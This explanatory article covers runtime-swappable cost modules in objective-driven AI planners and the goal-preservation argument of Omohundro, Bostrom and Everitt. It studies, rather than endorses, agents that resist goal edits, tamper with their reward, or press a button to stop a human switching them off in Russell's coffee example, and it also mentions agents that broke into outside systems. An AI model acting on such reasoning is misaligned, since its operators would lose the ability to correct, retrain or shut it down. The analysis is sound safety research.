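# Runtime-swappable cost modules and the incentive to preserve one's own goals

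## How does an objective-driven system plan, and what can operators change while it runs?

A runtime-swappable cost module is the part of an AI system that scores possible futures, and people can change it while the system runs. It belongs to a family of designs that the computer scientist Yann LeCun calls objective-driven in *Objective-Driven AI* (2024). An objective-driven system predicts the outcomes of many possible courses of action, gives each predicted outcome a number called the cost, and carries out the course of action with the lowest cost. Whoever sets the cost therefore sets what the system pursues. Much of the literature instead uses a reward or utility that the system tries to maximize, which is the same idea with the sign reversed.

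According to an old argument in AI safety, a capable agent has a reason to stop people from changing its goal, since an agent with a different goal would do less to achieve the current one. This design lets operators swap in a new cost between actions without training anything. Whether the agent still has that reason depends on the details of how it plans.

Engineers have built planners of this general kind for decades. *Predictive Sampling* (Howell, Gileadi and colleagues, 2022) dates the idea to the late 1960s and its first publication to 1978, and lists chemical and nuclear plants, road vehicles and humanoid robots among its applications. Classical controllers rely on equations of motion written by engineers. In the newer systems, a neural network called the world model learns, largely from video, to predict the results of a sequence of actions.

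### The planning loop

Suppose a robot arm with a camera has the task of putting a cup on a shelf. One round of planning runs as follows.

1. An encoder turns the camera image into a list of numbers that describes the present state.
2. The planner, which is the search procedure, proposes a batch of candidate action sequences, each a fixed number of steps long.
3. The world model predicts the states that would follow from each candidate, and takes each predicted state as the starting point for the next prediction.
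4. The cost module scores the predicted states and adds up the result for each candidate.
5. The planner uses the scores to propose better candidates, and repeats steps 2 to 4 until the time or the budget runs out.
6. The arm carries out the first action of the best sequence. The camera takes a new image, and the round starts again.

In symbols, let $s_0$ be the encoded present state, $f$ the world model and $T$ the number of steps in a plan. The planner looks for the actions

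$$a^{*}_{0},\dots,a^{*}_{T-1} \;=\; \arg\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{T-1}} \; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{i} w_i\, c_i(s_t, a_{t-1}), \qquad s_{t} = f(s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}).$$

Each $c_i$ is one term of the cost, such as the distance from the goal or the energy spent, and $w_i$ is the weight on that term. Here, an edit is any change that operators make to the cost module while the system runs. It alters the $c_i$ or the $w_i$ and leaves $f$ unchanged.

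Engineers call the sixth step receding-horizon planning, or model predictive control. Small prediction errors add up from step to step, so a planner that worked out the whole task once and executed it without checking would soon go wrong. Planning again after every action lets the planner correct these errors using a new observation. It also lets edits to the cost take effect quickly. The planner uses the current cost in every round, so a new cost governs the next choice of action, even in the middle of a task.

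The search in step 5 can take several forms. If every part of the system is differentiable, the planner can compute how a small change in an action would change the total cost, then adjust the action to lower it. Many robot planners instead use the cross-entropy method. They draw action sequences at random from a bell curve, keep the few with the lowest cost, shift and narrow the curve to fit those, and repeat. The planner in *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) drew 800 samples in each of ten passes. Both methods use only the numerical cost of candidate actions, whatever that cost measures.

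### One swap, with numbers

Suppose the search has narrowed to two plans. Plan A would leave the robot 2 units from its goal and use 5 units of energy. Plan B would leave it 4 units away and use 1 unit. The operators have set the weights to 1 for distance and 0.1 for energy. Plan A's total cost is 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 and plan B's is 4 + 0.1 = 4.1, so the robot carries out the first action of plan A.

Now an operator raises the weight on energy to 1. Plan A costs 2 + 5 = 7 and plan B costs 4 + 1 = 5, so the robot follows plan B. Nobody has retrained anything, and the world model makes the same predictions as before. The two totals are equal when 2 + 5*w* = 4 + *w*, so the robot switches to plan B once the energy weight *w* rises above 0.5.

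An operator could also change a term of the cost by moving the goal, leaving the weights alone. If the new goal lies 6 units from where plan A ends and 3 units from where plan B ends, the original weights give totals of 6.5 and 3.1, so plan B again has the lower total.

In a system with no separate cost, by contrast, a single network maps the camera image straight to an action, and engineers have shaped that network by rewarding some behaviour or by training it on demonstrations. The network may well trade distance against energy, but the trade-off is spread over millions of weights, so an operator can't change it by raising one number from 0.1 to 1. Engineers have to alter the reward or collect new demonstrations, retrain the network, and then test whether its behaviour has changed as intended and in no other way.

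Many trained networks also accept a goal at run time, as a sentence or a picture, and operators can change that goal instantly. But the network's response depends on what its training covered. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) report a probable example in *RoboJEPA*. When they gave text instructions to a trained policy called π0.5, it picked up and placed objects in 53% of trials but never lifted an object when told to. They suspect that verbs such as "lift" are rare in the data used to adapt it. Their own planner, which measures its distance from a picture of the finished task, lifted the object in half of its trials. The two systems differed in training and in the form of the goal, and Zholus and colleagues offer the comparison only as context. It still illustrates that a planner can pursue a goal that no training example names, provided that the world model predicts well enough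 and the cost measures the right thing.

### The modules of LeCun's proposal

*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) gives the fullest description of an agent built around such a loop. It is a position paper, and LeCun does not claim to have been the first to propose most of its parts. He worked at Meta at the time and has since left to build world models at a startup, AMI (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). The proposal divides the agent as follows.

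| Module | What it does | What can change during a run |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Estimates the present state of the world from the sensors | The configurator adjusts it to the task |
| World model | Fills in what the sensors miss and predicts future states | The configurator adjusts it; it can also learn from new observations |
| Intrinsic cost | Scores how bad a state is at that moment | The weights on its terms, but not the terms |
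| Critic | Estimates the intrinsic cost still to come | It learns, and the configurator can point it at a subgoal |
| Actor | Proposes action sequences and searches for the cheapest | The configurator adjusts it |
| Short-term memory | Stores states and their costs, from which the critic learns | Its contents |
| Configurator | Sets up the other modules for the task at hand | Its settings for each task |

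The critic is there because the planner can look only so far ahead. It stands in for everything beyond the last predicted step. The total cost of a state *s* is a weighted sum of both parts,

$$C(s) = \sum_i u_i\, IC_i(s) + \sum_j v_j\, TC_j(s),$$

where the $IC_i$ are the intrinsic terms, the $TC_j$ are the terms of the critic, and the configurator sets the weights $u_i$ and $v_j$. LeCun gives pain, hunger and the urge to stand up as examples of intrinsic terms for a robot, and wants them closed to learning and to outside modification so that the agent cannot drift into bad behaviour. The swappable part of this design is therefore narrower than the phrase "replaceable goal" suggests. It consists of the weights and the critic.

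The actor can also work without planning. In LeCun's Mode-1, a trained policy turns the perceived state directly into an action, much as in the single-network system above. Mode-2 runs the full planning loop, which LeCun notes is demanding because it ties up the agent's only world model for one task at a time. An agent can practise in Mode-2 and train a Mode-1 policy to imitate the results.

In a 2024 lecture, LeCun describes a simpler design. A task objective measures how far the predicted outcome is from the goal, and guardrail objectives are fixed terms that penalise unsafe states whatever the task. The task objective applies to the final predicted state, and the guardrails apply to every state on the way. LeCun describes this planning procedure as identical to model predictive control, and presents the architecture as a route to systems that are controllable and safe by design.

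The configurator remains the vaguest part of the design. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) lists how to build and train it among the open questions. The working planners described next have no configurator. Instead, a person or a short script configures them by supplying a picture or moving a slider.

### What users can change in working planners

MuJoCo MPC, software that Howell and colleagues released in 2022, offers the plainest example of an edit and one of the older ones. It plans for simulated robots using a physics simulator instead of a learned world model. Its cost is a sum of weighted terms, like the formula above. The cost for making a humanoid stand up has six terms, including the height of the head above the feet, with a weight of 100, sideways drift, with a weight of 10, and effort, with a weight of 0.025. The user can adjust each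 weight with an on-screen slider while the robot moves. The behaviour changes at once, because a planning update took between 1 and 20 milliseconds in the examples that Howell and colleagues tested. In another task, a robot hand turns a cube while the user sets the target orientation.

Howell and colleagues acknowledge that such a planner is short-sighted, because its score ignores anything beyond a fixed horizon. One of their remedies is a learned estimate of the cost still to come, which LeCun calls the critic. Another is a second, slower agent that sets the planner's cost function and would therefore be a non-human operator.

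In the planners of 2025 and 2026, the goal is usually a photograph. V-JEPA 2-AC, the robot version of Assran and colleagues' system at Meta, uses an encoder trained on more than a million hours of internet video. A separate predictor was then trained on under 62 hours of robot-arm recordings, without rewards or task labels. These planners are called latent because they predict the encoder's summary of the next image instead of its pixels. The cost is the distance between the summary predicted for the end of the plan and the summary of the goal photograph, so replacing the photograph changes the goal.

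For picking up an object and placing it elsewhere, Assran and colleagues gave the system three photographs as successive goals: the arm gripping the object, the object near its destination, and the object in place. The system pursued the first for four steps, the second for the next ten, and the third for the last four. Each switch replaced the cost mid-run and left the trained networks unchanged, but the switches followed a preset schedule rather than an operator's decision to change the task.

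*LeWAM* (Fu, Siebert and colleagues, 2026) also takes a goal image but searches differently. A policy trained alongside the world model proposes action sequences suited to the goal image. The planner then refines them using gradient descent to reduce the distance to the goal, with a small penalty for straying far from the proposals. A new goal image changes both the policy's proposals and the planner's cost. If an operator added an energy term to the cost, it would presumably affect only the refinement, since the policy never learned to account for one.

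Some latent planners also have adjustable weights. *AdaJEPA* (2026) writes the cost as a sum of distances to the goal, with a separate weight for each predicted step, so a user can reward progress along the way or only arrival. It also lets the world model keep learning from each new observation during the run, where other systems keep it frozen. For one task, *Progress-JEPA* (2026) blends the cost of the final state with an average over the whole path. These weights determine when distance to the goal counts, but they do not yet balance one aim against another, as the sliders in MuJoCo MPC do.

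Researchers already rely on the separation between cost and world model in their experiments. One test in *Progress-JEPA* keeps the trained model, the search methods and the starting conditions fixed and changes only the cost, to see which version reaches its goals most often. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) also leaves the encoder and the world model unchanged. These experiments are good evidence that swapping the cost is technically easy. But the costs in these tests are different ways of measuring progress towards the same goal, and swapping them is a less drastic change than giving a running system a different purpose.

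### How capable these planners are

Latent planners look close to reliable on simulated benchmarks, but their success rates are lower on real robots and for distant goals. *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates of 87% to 100% on three of its four tasks. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) reports an average of 94.8% on four tasks, compared with 77.5% for the usual search on the same frozen world model. Since the world model was the same, a good part of the usual search's failures came from how it searched for and scored plans, not from the model's predictions.

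| Planner | Setting | Success |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2-AC (Assran and colleagues) | Real arms in two laboratories; three goal images for pick-and-place, one otherwise | Reaching 100%; grasping 65% (cup) and 25% (box); pick-and-place 80% (cup) and 65% (box) |
| RoboJEPA, largest model (Zholus and colleagues) | Real arm, one image of the final state | Grasping 67%; lifting 50%; pick-and-place 27% |
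| LeWAM (Fu and colleagues) | Ten simulated tasks | 93.5% on average |
| LeWAM (Fu and colleagues) | Four simulated tasks, goal 100 steps away | 46.2% on average |

The two pick-and-place results are compatible because people do part of the planning when they supply three photographs that break the task into stages, while a planner given one photograph has to find the stages itself. The setups also differ in other ways, so the gap doesn't measure progress or decline between 2025 and 2026. LeWAM has also run on a physical robot, with 33.3% success across three tasks, but in those tests the trained policy acted directly and the planner was switched off.

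Planning speed varies even more. V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds to plan each action on a single graphics card, looking one action ahead, while a planner built on a video-generation model took four minutes. The largest RoboJEPA model takes several seconds to plan several steps, running on many processors. LeWAM, a much smaller model, computes about 52 plans a second in simulation. These planning times are also how long an operator waits for an edit to take effect.

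A goal image can fail to capture what the operator intended. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (2026) examines a planner that uses the ordinary squared distance to the goal on a simple task. In every failed run, the agent got stuck in a region far from the goal. The usual cost relies on states with similar summaries being close together in the world, and sometimes they are not. An edit therefore immediately and reliably changes the number the planner minimizes, but it does not guarantee that a low number corresponds to what the operator intended.

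Zholus and colleagues trained such systems with 22 million to 8 billion parameters and found that planning success rose with the computation used in training. The models learned to move the arm first, then to hold an object, then to steer round an obstacle. They learned to push an object towards a target last, and no model managed it with less than about 10²² arithmetic operations of training. According to Assran and colleagues, long plans remain hard because prediction errors accumulate and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with the length of the plan.

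The world models are also narrow in that they leave out edits to the goal. The predictor in V-JEPA 2-AC learned from four-second clips of a robot arm at a table. Its inputs are the encoded camera image, the arm's position and the proposed actions, but not the goal photograph. While the arm is reaching for the cup with the first photograph as its goal, the predictions do not include the switch to a second photograph after four steps.

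## Why would an agent resist a change to its goals?

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the best-known form of the argument that a capable agent has a reason to protect its goal. His paper *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) concluded that almost all advanced AI systems would protect their goals from modification. The philosopher Nick Bostrom refined the argument and, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), called the resulting aim goal-content integrity, also known as goal preservation. The argument has six premises.

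1. The agent predicts the results of its possible actions and takes the action whose results best serve its goal.
2. For this comparison it uses the goal it has at the moment of choosing.
3. The goal concerns the future, so the agent's later actions can help or hinder it.
4. Those later actions will serve whatever goal the agent has by then.
5. Actions that serve a different goal will usually do less for the present one.
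6. The agent can predict all this, and something it could do would make the change less likely.

An agent has a reason to resist a change to its goals if the change would make it achieve less of what it currently values. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) gives the example of a chess-playing robot that someone tries to modify to play checkers too. Suppose the robot has time for 1,000 more games and would split them evenly between chess and checkers after the change. Its present goal counts only chess, so by that goal it would lose 500 games. Preventing the change is worthwhile if doing so takes less time than playing 500 games. The new goal need not be harmful or even opposed to the old one, although it can be. For example, Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) describes a book-loving agent that an arsonist persuades to burn books.

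The argument applies even if the robot feels nothing about its goal. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, points out that talk of an AI's fears and goals can be metaphorical, since a system that pursues an objective through complex plans will act as if it had them. Bostrom avoids Omohundro's word "drive" for a similar reason. People have good reasons to file their tax returns, but nobody would say they have a drive to.

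Bostrom also limits the argument to final goals, the ones an agent pursues for their own sake. An agent should readily drop a subgoal when it learns of a better way to achieve its final goal. For software, Bostrom considers keeping the final goal more fundamental than survival. A program that can copy itself has little reason to protect any one copy, but it has reason to make sure its copies share its goal.

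Omohundro expected advanced systems of any design to preserve their goals unless designers explicitly counteracted this tendency. But premises 2 and 4 describe a particular way of scoring plans, and engineers can build agents that score plans differently.

### Three ways to score a plan

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) turned the argument into theorems in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. At each step in their model, the agent acts in the world and chooses the utility function it will use from the next step on. It can keep its current function or install any other without penalty, which deliberately exaggerates what a real agent could do. The model leaves out changes made by other people, but an agent facing an operator's edit has the same comparison to make between a future with its present goal and a future with a different one.

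Let $h_k$ be the history of actions and observations up to step $k$. The utility function $u_t$, in force at step $t$, gives each history a number between 0 and 1. The discount factor $\gamma$, also between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. The theorems compare three ways of valuing an action at step $t$:

$$Q^{\text{future-scored}}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{present}}\Big[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_{k+1}(h_k)\Big]$$

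$$Q^{\text{edit-ignoring}}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{present}}\Big[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_{t}(h_k)\Big]$$

$$Q^{\text{edit-accounting}}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{actual}}\Big[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_{t}(h_k)\Big]$$

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. $\mathbb{E}_{\text{present}}$ is the average over possible futures if the agent's present policy chooses every later action. $\mathbb{E}_{\text{actual}}$ is the average if each later action comes from whatever policy is in force at that time. The formulas differ only in which utility function scores the later steps and which policy the agent expects to choose its later actions.

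| Planner | Name used by Everitt and colleagues | Scores later steps by | Expects later actions to follow | Changes to its own goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future-scored | Hedonistic | The goal then in force | The present policy | Seeks them |
| Edit-ignoring | Ignorant | The present goal | The present policy | Is indifferent to them |
| Edit-accounting | Realistic | The present goal | The policy then in force | Avoids them |

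Theorem 14 shows that the future-scored planner can reach the highest possible score by installing a utility function that returns 1 for every history, whatever it then does in the world. No step can score more than 1, so no plan can be worth more than $1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 when $\gamma$ is 0.9. Everitt and colleagues imagine a chess program that types its moves into a text interface. A bug lets it type a command that sets its utility to 1 forever, and by its own scoring that command is at least as good as any chess move. The theorem still holds if the planner correctly predicts how the change would alter its later behaviour. It doesn't determine whether the program would afterwards care only about keeping anyone from restoring the old function, or wouldn't even mind being switched off.

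Theorem 15 concerns the edit-ignoring planner. If two plans differ only in that one installs a new goal along the way, the planner predicts the same later actions for both, because it assumes that its present policy will choose them. It also scores both plans by its present goal, so they have exactly the same value. The planner therefore has no reason either to change its goal or to avoid changing it, and it might damage itself by accident. Despite the paper's name for it, the planner need not be ignorant of self-modification. Everitt and colleagues note that an agent could have a world model that includes self-modification and still score its plans this way.

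Theorem 16 shows that an edit-accounting planner will only make changes that are harmless to its original goal. Suppose the planner has so far acted optimally by its original utility function, and is considering a new policy that would do worse by that function after some possible observation. The planner gives every observation a nonzero probability, so adopting the new policy has a strictly lower expected value than keeping the old one, and the planner rejects it. The same reasoning applies to the next step. The planner may still rewrite itself to run faster, since that leaves its choices as good as before. It could also adopt a policy that would act badly in situations it will never reach.

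An agent will preserve its goal only if it judges the future by its present goal and correctly predicts that a changed goal would change its later actions. Everitt and colleagues were mainly looking for agents that could rewrite themselves but would choose not to, so they considered the edit-accounting planner the safe one. But they acknowledge that this planner will resist correction if its designers made a mistake in the first utility function. It may even switch off its own exploration, because exploring usually lowers its utility in the short run.

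### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, put a user who can correct the goal into a small grid of squares. The agent moves around the grid and can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user intends it to collect diamonds. At each step the agent receives

$$R_t=\theta_{\text{diamond},t}\times(\text{diamonds in the goal area})+\theta_{\text{rock},t}\times(\text{rocks in the goal area}).$$

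The two numbers $\theta$ are part of the grid too. Each number has its own square, and the agent flips the number between −1 and +1 by standing on that square. The numbers start out wrong, with +1 for rocks and −1 for diamonds. If the agent steps on the user's square, the user sets both numbers to the intended values. The reward at each step depends on the numbers as follows.

| In the goal area | Initial numbers (rock +1, diamond −1) | After the user's correction (rock −1, diamond +1) | After tampering (both +1) |
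|---|---|---|---|
| One rock | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| One diamond | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| One of each | 0 | 0 | 2 |

A standard reinforcement learner maximizes the reward it will actually receive, which depends on the numbers in force at each step. It is therefore a future-scored planner. Its best strategy is to set both numbers to +1 and then collect both rocks and diamonds.

An edit-accounting agent judges its plans by the initial numbers, under which each diamond is worth −1. It predicts that meeting the user would lead it to collect diamonds, so it walks around the user, stays off the squares that hold the numbers, and gathers rocks.

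The edit-ignoring agent also plans with the initial numbers, but it predicts that it will keep collecting rocks whether or not it meets the user, so a detour has no benefit. The user's square is directly below the agent's starting square, on the way to the objects, so the agent crosses it and the user corrects the numbers. At the next step, the agent plans with the new numbers and gathers diamonds as intended.

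Everitt and colleagues derived these behaviours from the definition of an optimal agent, not from training runs. Their results reliably describe what each scoring rule favours, but leave open whether a trained agent would discover the tampering. The good outcome for the edit-ignoring agent also depends on the layout. If the user stood in a far corner, this agent would have no reason to go there and would just gather rocks, whereas an agent built to learn what the user intends would have a reason to visit. The edit-ignoring agent would also have no reason to avoid accidentally flipping a number on a square along its route. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the choice between the two designs depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it.

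The paper explains the differences by tracing causes in diagrams. An agent has an instrumental goal to bring about an event if it can cause the event and the event would raise its reward. For the standard learner, an action can change the numbers, which directly affect the reward. For the edit-accounting agent, changed numbers don't directly affect the score, but they change its later actions and therefore what ends up in the goal area, which the agent scores by the old numbers. For the edit-ignoring agent, this causal path is missing because its plans leave out any effect of the numbers on its later actions. Such diagrams can rule out an incentive but can't prove that one exists, because a possible cause may turn out to have no effect.

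### What the result assumes

The results for the last two agents depend on assumptions about the reward function, including that it is private, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's own actions. If others can read the function and respond to it, the agent may gain by changing it, for example to convince a negotiating partner that it will cooperate. An edit-ignoring agent can also have this incentive, because its plans can include how the partner would react even though they leave out how a new goal would change its own behaviour.

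Everitt and colleagues also assume that the reward is state-based, meaning that it depends on what happens in the world and not on what the reward function is at the time. Omohundro gives the odd example of an agent whose goal violates this because it is to maximize the time during which its stored utility function is zero. The agent best achieves this goal by replacing it. Any goal about one's own goals can have a similar effect, again on both agents.

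The last assumption is that the reward function is uninformative, meaning that an agent can learn nothing from it about what will happen next. This assumption matters only for the edit-accounting agent. Suppose operators raise a robot's energy weight only when they know a power cut is coming. The robot could then learn of the power cut from the edit, and it might provoke the operators into reacting to find out what they know. An edit-ignoring agent has no such motive, because its plans assume that it will not observe any later reward function.

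If all three assumptions hold, an edit-accounting agent's only possible reason to influence its reward function is to preserve it. An edit-ignoring agent has no reason to influence its reward function as long as privacy and state-based reward hold. Everitt and colleagues concede that in many settings the assumptions will not fully hold. When one fails, the agent may gain an extra reason to seek or prevent a change, so the failure does not by itself make the agent easier to correct.

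### Naive and sophisticated choosers

Economists had already studied the difference between edit-ignoring and edit-accounting planners in people whose preferences change over time. In February, many people would rather do seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April than eight hours on 15 April, but when 1 April comes, they would rather wait and do the eight hours. *Doing It Now or Later*, by O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999), compares naive people, who believe their future preferences will match their present ones, with sophisticated people, who know they won't. The paper credits the distinction to Strotz's *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955) and to Pollak.

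Naive and sophisticated people both judge the future by what they prefer now, and differ only in what they expect themselves to do later. Only a sophisticated person would join a savings club that locks money away until Christmas, or book into an alcohol clinic, because a naive person expects to make the right choice when the time comes.

The mathematics also applies to artificial agents. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives an example of an agent that weights the rewards of three steps by 2, 1 and 2, but when it reaches the second step, it will weight the two remaining rewards by 3 and 1. It has to choose between stopping immediately and going on.

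| Path | Rewards | Value as judged at step 1 | Value as judged at step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | 4, 0, 0 | 8 | – |
| Go on, then take the quick reward | 1, 3, 0 | 5 | 9 |
| Go on, then wait | 1, 1, 3 | 9 | 6 |

At the first step, the agent likes the last path best, so a naive agent goes on, expecting 9. At the second step, it prefers the quick reward and takes it, which is worth only 5 by its original weights. A sophisticated agent predicts this, stops at once and gets 8. It would also give up any amount less than 1 to bind itself to waiting, because it would still end up with more than 8. An edit-accounting planner makes the same kind of trade when it spends effort on preventing an edit.

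An agent can have this problem without any edit. In another of Lattimore and Hutter's examples, an agent can collect a reward once, and the reward grows slightly with each step the agent waits, from 1/2 to 2/3 and so on. An agent that looks only two steps ahead always prefers to wait one more step, so it waits forever and receives nothing. Receding-horizon planners also look a fixed number of steps ahead. They are common in games, though Lattimore and Hutter think serious cases of the problem are rare there.

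The comparison with economics fails on the question of whose judgement counts. It is natural to side with the earlier self who made the plan when a person gives in to temptation, but operators who correct a mistaken goal side with the later goal. What counts as a loss under the naive agent's old goal may be exactly what the operators want.

Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, consider an advanced AI that expects its preferences to drift. Such an agent might rewrite its utility function so that its future self ranks outcomes as it does now. It might also constrain its future self in other ways, even by reducing that self's intelligence or resources. So an agent may have to change its stored goal to preserve what that goal currently favours.

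### When changing one's goal pays

The main published objection to premise 5 is that an agent can sometimes serve its present goal best by adopting another. Omohundro and Bostrom both list such cases. An agent might delete an unused part of a complicated goal if storing that part takes more resources than it is worth. An agent might also deter attackers by adding a desire for revenge to its goal and letting them see it, a case that Omohundro credits to Carl Shulman.

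Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, develop the objection furthest. They consider an AI that promises to reward a person called Alice if she treats it well. Suppose good treatment raises the AI's utility by 10 and giving the reward lowers it by 3. Once Alice has done her part, the AI gains nothing by rewarding her, so she expects it to break its promise and treats it badly. If the AI visibly changes its goal to include a penalty of more than 3 for breaking promises, Alice can trust it and treat it well. The AI then gains 7, as measured by its original goal.

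Changing its goal to win others' trust helps an AI only if it cares how they treat it and they can see at least part of the goal. Miller and colleagues suggest that an AI surrounded by equally powerful rivals might give up almost all of its original goal to survive. But they expect an AI that quickly became more powerful than everyone else to keep its goal, because it would not need anyone's trust.

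These cases show that an agent will not always protect its goal, but neither Omohundro nor Bostrom claimed that it would. The cases are consistent with premise 2, because in each one the agent judges the change by its existing goal before accepting it. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* suggests that a system might accept a new goal for payment if it were poor, or to avoid destruction if it were defeated. This gives operators little reassurance, because such a system accepts the edit to avoid a worse alternative and would lose that reason if the threat disappeared.

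Another objection is that people often let their values change. Some choose to have a child knowing that they will come to care about it in ways they don't yet. Bostrom replies that people may not know exactly what their final goals are, or may value becoming the kind of person who cares for someone else. On this reading, a parent's change of values serves something the parent already valued. But if any change of values can count as fulfilling some deeper value, human examples can't be used to test the argument.

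The future-scored planner raises the same difficulty because it seeks to replace its goal. Miller and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which an AI tampers with its own internal record of success. They argue that such an AI never changed its final goal, because the goal was always a high number and its designers had misunderstood it. One could likewise say that the future-scored planner has a permanent goal of scoring highly. The general claim that agents preserve their goals would then still hold, but the preserved goal would not be the one the operators wrote.

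The edit-ignoring planner is harder to explain away, since it keeps no goal, either written or hidden. Omohundro's best reply would be that such a planner won't last. He argues that self-improving systems will remove any irrationality that makes them waste resources or lets others exploit them, and the naive agent that ended up with 5 instead of 8 is open to such losses. But an edit-ignoring planner would not correct this itself, because Theorem 15 shows that it gains nothing, by its own scoring, from becoming an edit-accounting planner. The pressure to change would have to come from outside, for example from developers who prefer systems that predict their own behaviour well.

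## Does keeping the goal in a replaceable module remove the reason to resist?

When a driver changes the destination mid-journey, the navigation unit drops the old route and works out a new one from the present position. An objective-driven system takes its goal as an input in much the same way. This similarity offers some hope that, contrary to the classical argument, such a system would have no reason to resist a change of goal.

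### The hopeful case

Each planning round uses the current state and the current cost to choose one action. Between rounds, no part of the system compares futures, so nothing in it can evaluate an edit made then as a loss. The next round minimizes the new cost just as thoroughly.

If the planner interferes with its operators, they can also add a term to the cost that penalizes interference. They don't have to retrain a network that still has its old tendencies.

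LeCun defended much of this case in a 2019 online argument with the computer scientist Stuart Russell over whether a robot sent to fetch coffee would protect itself. According to the transcript, *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, LeCun replied that the robot's self-preservation disappears once it has delivered the coffee, and people can then turn it off. He thought only very foolish designers would omit safeguard terms from a powerful machine's objective, and only incompetent ones would omit a way to add terms when unforeseen bad behaviour appeared. He also expected machines to be easier to control than people, because engineers can modify a machine's objective directly, while laws and education shape human aims only indirectly.

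LeCun made his strongest statement in February 2026, in reply to Yoshua Bengio. Bengio had argued at a summit in Delhi that AI systems should make predictions without having any goal, since goals could give them dangerous drives. In his reply, reproduced in the blog post *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom*, LeCun says that a system without an objective can't do anything useful, and that language models are unsafe because they have no objectives and merely imitate the people who wrote their training text. He recommends systems that can do nothing except fulfil the goals people give them ("by construction, the system must fulfill the goal we give it") and that are bound by their guardrails in the same way.

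LeCun's and Bengio's positions are closer than this exchange suggests. Bengio told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that companies want agents with goals, and that a predictor without goals could serve in the short term as a better guardrail around agents they don't trust. The world model at the centre of an objective-driven system is also a predictor without a task goal. LeCun would attach a cost and a search procedure to the predictor and let the resulting system act, whereas Bengio would use the predictor to check another system's actions.

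LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, repeats the safety claim. It describes its planned systems as controllable and safe, and says they will plan their actions "subject to safety guardrails". In an article carried by Singapore's Economic Development Board, LeCun more cautiously calls them "safer and, in a way, more controllable" than language models. He also expects people to stay in charge of systems that surpass them. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he compares future AI to research assistants who may be better scientists than their boss but still work on what the boss chooses.

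By the autumn of 2026, several companies' agents had broken into outside systems, which tested this confidence. LeCun told Fortune that he had "zero concerns" about these incidents (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He called them entirely preventable and blamed leaky test environments, adding that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". If so, the incidents are awkward for his own proposal, because an agent that faithfully pursues its given goal can still do something its operators would have forbidden. The protection then has to come from the guardrails or the test environment. LeCun could answer that his systems would have guardrail terms built in, whereas language models do not.

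Some of his optimism rests on forecasts about capability rather than on the architecture. Park (2026), a reporter for the Korean news site iNews24, quotes him in Seoul on 12 October dismissing an AI takeover as science fiction. His reasons were that present AI is not clever enough to control humanity and that progress will be gradual. Those forecasts could be right even if a replaceable cost module made no difference to safety, and they are no reason to think a very capable planner would be safe.

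### What the construction guarantees

The search is guaranteed to return the candidate with the lowest predicted cost among those it has tried, and a trained network offers no comparable guarantee. But the system can still fail to fulfil the goal, as happened in the failed trials on real robots.

The guarantee that guardrails provide depends on how engineers build them. LeCun's 2024 slides show guardrails as costs, which the planner minimizes together with the task cost. Suppose a robot can cross a crowded corridor at a task cost of 20 or go around it at 32, and a guardrail adds 10 for entering the crowd. The totals are 30 and 32, so the robot enters the crowd. If the guardrail is instead a constraint, as in the February reply, the planner discards every plan that breaks it, however low the plan's task cost. A constraint is safer here, though the engineers must also decide what the robot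 does when no plan satisfies it.

Neither version settles whether the system would resist an edit, because "the goal we give it" can mean either the goal in force now or whatever goal people give it from time to time. On the first reading, an agent that can only fulfil its present goal is the agent in the classical argument. That agent compares possible futures by the goal it has when it chooses. LeCun needs the second reading, on which the agent serves its operators' latest instruction. The loop does follow the latest instruction whenever a new cost arrives, but it doesn't follow that the planner, while the old cost is in force, will leave the operators free to send a new one.

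In Russell's example from the 2019 debate, which the post *Fetch The Coffee!* quotes in full, an agent's only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human might switch the agent off, and the agent can press a button that disables the human. Russell concludes that the best solution includes pressing the button, however small the chance of being switched off, and that the agent needs no hatred or survival instinct to do so.

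Suppose the coffee is worth 1, the agent's chance of being switched off first is *p*, and pressing the button reduces its payoff by *k*. The agent expects 1 − *p* if it doesn't press and gets 1 − *k* if it does, so it presses whenever *k* is less than *p*. If *k* is 0, any positive *p* is enough. LeCun's remedy was to add a safeguard term, which works in this toy problem because a penalty of 1 or more for pressing the button removes the reason to press it at any value of *p*.

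However, the remedy covers only what the designers foresaw. The neuroscientist Tony Zador, who took LeCun's side, said reassuringly that an all-powerful robot wouldn't need to kill anyone, because it could put a forcefield around its off switch. Russell answered that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the outcomes he wants to avoid, and a penalty on the button does not prevent it.

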